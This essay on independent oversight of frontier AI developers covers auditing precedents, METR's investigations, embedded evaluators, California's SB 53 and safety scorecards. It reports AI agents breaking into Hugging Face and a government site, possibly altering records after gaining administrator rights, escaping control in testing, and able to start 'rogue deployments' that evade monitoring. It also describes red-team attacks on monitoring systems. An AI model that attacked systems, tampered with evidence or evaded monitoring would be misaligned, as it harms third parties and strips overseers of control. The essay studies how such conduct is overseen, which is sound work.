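Audit firms depend on their reputations even more than nuclear companies do, since investors have little other reason to believe audited accounts. After several corporate scandals in the 1970s, members of Congress considered putting auditors under direct federal control. In 1977 the profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, proposed instead that firms auditing public companies have another firm review their work every three years. A five-member Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of prominent people from outside accounting, would supervise the reviews and report publicly.

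Large audit firms mostly reviewed one another, much as AI developers would under Musk's suggestion that they test one another's models. The auditors' experience is discouraging. A firm that wrote a harsh review could expect one in return, and critics pointed out that no large firm had ever failed a review. Around the turn of 2002, weeks after the energy company Enron collapsed, Deloitte gave a clean report to Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron's accounts.

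The Public Oversight Board depended on dues from the firms for its funding. In January 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees financial markets, published an investigation that found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, most involving staff who held investments in companies the firm audited. The SEC asked the board to find out whether other large firms had the same problem. The section of the accountants' institute that funded the board refused to pay for those reviews.

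The firms only had to refuse to pay for one investigation, just as the board was about to look at something serious. They did not have to abolish the board or cut its whole budget. A trust like the one Meta created for its Oversight Board would help prevent this, but only if the panel could spend the money on any inquiry it chose.

A new charter in 2001 was meant to make the accounting profession's Public Oversight Board more independent. The following January, during the Enron scandal, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt announced a plan for a new private body to oversee auditors. He had discussed it with the large accounting firms and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, but not with the board. Within days the board's members voted to dissolve it, and it closed that spring after 25 years.

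In July 2002 Congress replaced the audit profession's own oversight scheme with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which can inspect and penalise audit firms. The law makes public companies pay for the board, so audit firms can't withhold its funding. Like FINRA, it works under the SEC's supervision.

### The Global Network Initiative

Some of today's AI developers belong to the Global Network Initiative, in which rival companies submit to outside assessment. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Before then, Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison a journalist, and Congress had summoned the companies to explain their conduct in China. Members promise to protect their users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand personal data or the removal of posts.

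Every two or three years an independent assessor examines each company. The company chooses the assessor from a list the initiative has approved, and pays them. The assessor reads internal policies, interviews staff and studies how the company handled particular government demands. The initiative's board, which includes companies and the other groups, then decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to follow the principles and is improving over time.

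This is a modest test, and all 11 companies the board assessed in the round that ended in 2019 passed it. The public report describes some of the cases the assessors studied, often without naming the company, so readers can't easily tell which company handled its cases best.

The assessors also can't see everything, because companies may withhold legally privileged material and trade secrets, and the law forbids them to reveal some government demands. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and founding member, resigned in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. It no longer felt able to vouch for companies that couldn't tell it what the government was making them do.

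Through the initiative, competing technology companies have still agreed on common principles, opened some of their records to outsiders, and given critics seats on the body that judges them, which the AI companies have not done. But a company that performs badly risks losing little more than its membership, and many large internet companies went without membership for several years, including Facebook, which joined in 2013.

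### What AI developers have and what they lack

King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders", people outside the industry who know enough to judge a company. King later added, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, evaluate members clearly and impartially, and can revise their rules. The nuclear industry met most of these conditions and also had advantages that AI developers lack.

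AI developers have the advantage that only a handful of them are at the frontier, compared with about 1,500 firms in King and Lenox's study. Each can therefore see what the others are doing, and none can assume that its own conduct won't matter. But small numbers help most when every company joins. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, whereas SAFA's planners expect to start without Meta, and no American scheme is likely to include Moonshot AI or the other Chinese developers soon.

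It is less clear that one AI developer's failure would hurt the others. A serious accident could bring strict laws for all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. But an embarrassing failure at one developer may also send its customers to another. Nuclear companies had less to gain from one another's failures because regulation limited competition between them, so they could lend one another engineers without much fear of losing business. OpenAI would take a much larger risk if it lent its best safety researchers to an inspection of Anthropic, and Anthropic might not let them in.

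Outsiders also lack good measurements of AI developers' safety. The law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, and researchers needed those reports to discover that the programme was failing. There is no comparable public record of how often AI models escape their test environments or how much of developers' internal use of them goes unmonitored. Without one, an oversight scheme for AI could fail for years while its members reported steady progress.

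Above all, AI developers lack a penalty they can't avoid by leaving a safety body. No insurer is known to require frontier developers to belong to one as a condition of coverage. The United States has no federal agency that can shut down a frontier developer's operations as the NRC can shut down a reactor. Regulation is a real possibility, but the White House has so far left the companies to agree on standards among themselves. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that let the large investment banks assess much of their own risk. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns had failed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

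Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) are more hopeful. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, they draw on nuclear power and on aviation, where airlines share incident reports, to argue that voluntary schemes can make good use of the developers' expertise and money. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, which suggests they don't expect an industry body to manage alone.

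The developers could meet some of the conditions without waiting for a government. They could keep the oversight body separate from their lobbying, let it spend its money on any investigation it chooses, and give it inspectors who know the technology. They could also copy INPO's private meeting, since there are few enough chief executives to meet together. But INPO could keep its grades secret because the NRC was inspecting the same plants and could shut them down. If AI developers kept their grades secret without such a regulator, only their rivals would know which of them had done badly, and those rivals might have their own reasons to say nothing.

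## Who examines AI developers, and what are they allowed to see?

Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations spend two weeks inside a plant and watch its operators deal with simulated emergencies. Outsiders who examine AI developers have usually seen far less. Many read what the company publishes or test its models much as a customer would. In 2026 a few groups saw more, especially METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but they had to negotiate their access with the companies they were examining.

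### What each kind of access can verify

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't help an amateur break into a bank's computers, that staff use the model only under monitoring, and that managers would delay its release if the safety team objected. An outsider can check the first claim by testing the model, although a failed attempt shows only that those testers didn't find a way. Checking the second requires the company's logs, and checking the third requires asking the safety team in private what happened the last time it objected.

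| Access | What an examiner can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether a policy exists, and whether the company's statements agree with one another | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Model testing | What the model does under test | How staff use it, and any model the company hasn't shared |
| Internal records | Whether controls worked as described, as far as the records go | Records the company didn't hand over |
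| Staff interviews | How people make decisions, and how they compiled the records | What staff are afraid to say |
| Standing presence | Whether practice changes between reviews, and problems nobody thought to report | Whatever the agreement puts off limits |

Until recently, outside assessors mostly tested models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm or add evidence for claims about the models' abilities and safeguards.

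An examiner with internal records can also question the company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its models pose and has asked METR to review several of them. For one review in October 2025, METR drew on unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of using AI to automate AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey gave little evidence of the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right, but readers of the review can see that the support for it was weak.

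### Four levels of assurance

An examiner with little access can still write a confident report, so readers need a way to tell how much the examiner checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The levels describe how much an auditor has checked directly and how much it has taken on trust.

| Level | What it involves | Who should aim for it |
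|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Frontier AI generally, as a starting point |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole company | The developers closest to the state of the art, soon |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and more direct checking; not yet feasible | Pilot projects |
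| AAL-4 | Enough checking to rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | Pilot projects, after AAL-3 |

For now, no audit can rule out deception by a determined developer. An AAL-1 audit is still useful because it may find honest mistakes and careless claims.

The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the next few years, because it shifts auditors' attention from a single system to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request in testing, but the company might protect it so poorly that a thief could copy it and remove the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover information security as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and wider social harms such as addiction.

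All this requires access to training processes, governance records, staff and the allocation of computing power. Because developers worry about leaks, the paper borrows solutions from other fields, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. Auditors would examine governance and other slow-changing matters periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

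Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that carry out assessments, so they have an interest in a larger role for private auditors. But they concede that audits cost money, especially at higher levels, and that careful developers could be at a disadvantage if their rivals don't take part. They also present auditing as a complement to regulation and recommend substantial government involvement.

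### The Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face shows what a well-qualified group could learn with unusually good access. No authority ordered the investigation. On 28 July METR published a proposal for outside investigations of such incidents, and the next day it agreed with OpenAI to investigate this one. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It took no fee, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence.

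The agreement limited the work to seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and asked for the question about whether the test's design had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. They also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

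#### What they saw

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning. Its staff had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the set and noted in a draft that it might be incomplete. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search.

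In all, the investigators read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant message activity. An examiner who had accepted the first 285 transcripts would not have had this estimate. METR reports that it significantly expanded and revised its findings after each return visit.

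They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of data. They also could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

#### What they could publish

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. For example, METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

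That statement is a good safeguard because METR can judge the importance of a missing passage, which a reader can't do. It works only if METR is willing to use it against a company. METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

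#### What they could not establish

Some of the records were missing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that agents had altered others. OpenAI had reported that agents gained administrator rights over the relevant system by 19 July, a day before the company copied the messages. The investigators thought significant tampering was unlikely, but the events of that week were outside the scope of their investigation.

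The investigators also had more evidence than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that people sometimes took a while to notice. METR expects other errors remain. Having an auditor depend on the audited company's product is uncomfortable, but with six days and this much material, the investigators could probably have read very little of it otherwise.

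OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which METR had not seen in advance or agreed to verify. METR's report is therefore a separate account and is not an endorsement of OpenAI's.

### One examiner, four developers

An investigation of one incident can't show whether rival developers have the same weakness. METR tried to find out in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

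Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests and with published research, then sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt it) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). METR first wrote a private report for each company, then a public report on the industry. The companies decided which of their secrets the public report could disclose.

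The report concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. METR expected that limit to weaken substantially within months as models improved, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. According to The Decoder, the report also documented dozens of incidents across the major developers.

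The pilot was more independent than earlier work in one respect. METR had previously needed companies' approval for some evaluation reports, but none of the four companies could veto this one. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes.

Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without the public knowing. Readers therefore can't tell whether any companies started besides the four that finished. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says it made several of these choices partly to maintain good working relationships.

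These concessions probably persuaded four rivals to take part in something new, but they also remove much of the benefit of a shared examiner, since customers can't use the report to find out which developer monitors its agents best. METR has also tested the monitoring at two of the companies directly. It reported in March and October 2026 that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents, and that one employee each from METR and Redwood later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that each company's monitoring could have been stronger but doesn't indicate whose was better.

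### Embedded evaluators

Companies can prepare for evaluators' visits of a few days or weeks. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with ongoing, employee-level access who can notice things that happen between such visits. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses.

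The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

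Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and the regulator has the power to act on an unfavorable report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four groups on 16 November. The terms for both companies vary a great deal:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
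|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices, with employee-like access | Its own findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models might secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
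| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main readers |

METR will also look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

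In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Apollo's team of six is there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and the company limits whom they may talk to. None of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which is where an auditor would normally start. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, which asks for less than Altman did.

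Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Other agreements could usefully copy that rule. They should probably avoid another, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined, so the public might learn of a worried engineer's account only through a note that OpenAI would not confirm it.

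#### Protection from dismissal

Neither company is known to have promised not to end an evaluator's access early. Anthropic's terms at least allowed METR to publish its view of a redaction, but that right is less useful to an evaluator that has lost access.

The employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. Some weeks before it signed its agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC article. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to outside assessment. thezvi observes that all three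 had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. Whoever is right about the dismissals, their former colleagues have surely noticed this. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help if the company can't later find out who said what.

#### What the evaluators had done by December

Most of the embedded work was still in progress in early December. METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, and was investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had entered other organisations' systems. SecureBio was reviewing its chapter, and Anthropic said Faculty's work was at an early stage. At OpenAI, Apollo's four-month assessment, which began when it signed, was due to end in March 2027, and Transluce hoped to return early that year for about eight weeks with broader access. Published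 results do not yet show whether evaluators embedded in a company find more than those who visit.

### Who decides that an auditor is qualified?

The Accord lets each company choose its own external auditor and sets no qualifications for the role. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also has no rule on conflicts of interest, so an auditor could help design a company's controls and then certify them. The auditor could also agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if the rules required them. Her objection is still sound, and people without a financial interest have raised it too.

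Deciding what the qualification should be is harder because, as Desai points out, neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals have every skill the job needs. METR's staff could spot a bad experiment more quickly than an accountant could, but an accountant might be quicker to ask for a list of unlogged sessions.

California's Assembly Bill 1405, which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors. As drafted, it would have auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and let people report misconduct. The register would make it harder for a discredited auditor to hide its record from new clients. But enrolling would not test an auditor's competence, so a careless auditor with no complaints so far would look the same in the register as a careful one.

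Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme with several grades and specialisms, so that a group could qualify to test for biological risks without also qualifying to audit corporate governance. They also want an "auditor of auditors" to oversee the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It could withdraw accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. SAFA would also certify auditors under its founders' plan, but without government oversight. The choice of who certifies auditors matters more when the law requires audits, as it does in Illinois.

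### Who should pay?

Qualified auditors can still write false reports if the companies they audit choose and pay them. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where the law required polluting factories to hire certified auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

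They worked with the regulator and 473 factories, and randomly chose about half to try a new system. The other factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, whatever the report found.
- Independent engineers returned to some factories to measure the same pollutants again.
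- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure correctly.

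Emissions from factories under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to other factories, a moderate drop that came mostly from the largest polluters. Since the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

#### A shared fund for AI auditors

AI developers could copy most of this design. Suppose five of them paid into a fund at the start of each year. The fund would keep a list of accredited teams, exclude any with ties to the developer being examined, and choose one of the rest at random. It would pay that team a fixed fee and have a second team repeat part of the work. If the first team reported that 2 per cent of internal sessions had no monitoring and the second found 20 per cent in the same logs, the fund would have good reason to stop using the first.

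The second count is easiest when the result can be measured. Engineers can measure smoke again and get roughly the same number, but two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer under pressure. For questions like that, the second team could check whether the first had looked at enough evidence and reported its doubts. Few teams can do this work, so a random draw might often pick the same one. Random assignment would also be a poor fit for embedded evaluators, who become more useful as they get to know a company. Drawing a new team every two years might be a reasonable compromise.

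A fund would solve only part of METR's problem. METR already refuses payment from developers for its independent assessments, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It still softened some of its judgements because it needed companies to invite it back. In Gujarat, a factory had to admit the auditor it was assigned, and the regulator could punish the factory if the readings were bad. To copy that, the five developers would have to agree before the draw to admit whichever team was chosen, with the same access for all, and to let that team publish.

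## What should regular public reports contain, and do they change conduct?

Most people who want to know how safely an AI developer works have to rely on published reports. Developers write some of these themselves, such as the document that accompanies each new model. Others are scorecards, in which outsiders grade several developers using mainly what those developers have made public. A body with inside access to every developer could also ask them all the same questions and publish the answers in one report.

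Nobody regularly publishes a common report on AI developers. METR's pilot study of four companies in early 2026 came closest, but METR avoided comparing them.

### What California makes developers report

In the United States, developers' reports on themselves were largely voluntary until California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, must report more.

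| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; major changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before each new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | State officials |
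| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State officials |
| Annual report on incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | From January 2027 | Anyone, but as anonymous totals |

The law addresses catastrophic risks, roughly those where a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer's framework must explain how it assesses these risks and what safeguards it applies. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* adds that the framework must cover the company's internal governance, its incident response plans, and how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it.

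Developers still choose their own risk thresholds, but they are legally bound by the frameworks they publish. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty. This makes a published framework more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the wording vague.

The transparency report describes a model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

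The public does not see the incident reports or the summaries of internal risk, because the statute (reproduced by Counsel Stack) exempts them from California's public records law. Officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets or security.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident and making a materially false statement about compliance. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and legislators also added an exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any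 company that the law counts as large.

### SB 53's first year

When the law was new, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and gave companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

A bigger problem appeared in the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and the state concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories late in the process to cover only incidents that cause harm. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count,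 but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore break into another company's servers without their developer having to report it under SB 53.

In August, OpenAI asked California to widen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Random Lengths News reports that the governor's November proposals would also expand incident reporting.

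Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, reviewed the law in November in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They describe it as a way to gather evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the reasoning behind them, while public bodies check what the companies claim. They find that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed had become documented within a year, and that California still needs to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the office that receives the incident reports.)

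Critics doubt that SB 53's "trust but verify" approach includes much verification, and the law's first year largely supports them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law makes companies disclose their intentions, whereas an earlier bill that the governor vetoed would have required audits.

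In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by the company's own published framework. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. Outsiders could raise this early dispute because the framework was public, but OpenAI had written it, and an ambiguous passage gave the company a defence.

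#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. According to *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026), the state is suing under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 per violation plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims.

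*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reprints a passage in which the complaint describes the company's answers to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If that accusation is accurate, even an Attorney General with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened.

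According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this defence is fair, because there is no comparable count for Anthropic, Google or Meta, and no public figure for how many tests OpenAI ran.

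The state's first annual report will probably not answer the question, because it will combine all developers into anonymous totals. Unless the state changes its definition of an incident, the report could also list few or none for a year in which one company admits to more than 80.

### What can outsiders score?

Scorecards at least name the companies. The most detailed recent one is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which appears twice a year. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine developers until 3 June 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged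 their grades within each area, then averaged the areas.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

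The five developers that answered the survey took the top five places. This may be because careful companies are also more open, or because not answering lowered the other companies' grades. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify what companies tell it, and has to assume that their official reports are true.

The index's July edition ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+. The reviewers could not have known that OpenAI's agents had broken into an Australian government site in June, or that they attacked Hugging Face in July.

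Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own opinions. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could reasonably refuse to sign that statement and still run its tests well.

Scorecards are good at tracking what companies promise. The index uses mostly the same questions each time, so its reviewers could see that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development, a comparison that no single company was likely to publish. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with that finding.

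#### Did companies keep their White House promises?

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test their models before release and to protect model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

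A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company might have excellent security that it prefers not to describe, or almost none. The researchers recommended that companies making such promises also disclose how they keep them, in a form others can verify.

#### Openness is not the same as safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers started in 2023, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. The average score was 37 in the first edition and 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed some of the questions and companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14.

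IBM does not build the most capable models, so it has fewer dangerous abilities to disclose and perhaps fewer secrets to protect. A company could also get a high score by describing weak precautions in full. The index is still useful to other examiners, because they can check only the claims that developers make.

The Hiroshima Process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023, lets companies report on themselves by answering a common set of questions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, collects the answers and published an analysis of the first 20 organisations' submissions in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute calls this one of the first comparative views of how companies manage AI risks. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question. But companies take part voluntarily, mostly answer in prose,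 and don't have to let anyone verify their answers.

### What would a common report contain?

A common report could combine the Hiroshima Process's shared questions with the kind of access METR has had. An oversight body could publish one every three months, rather than once a year as NASA's panel does, because a developer may release several models in a year. The table uses invented figures to show what part of such a report might look like for two developers.

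| January to March | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use by AI agents | 40 million agent-hours | 5 million agent-hours |
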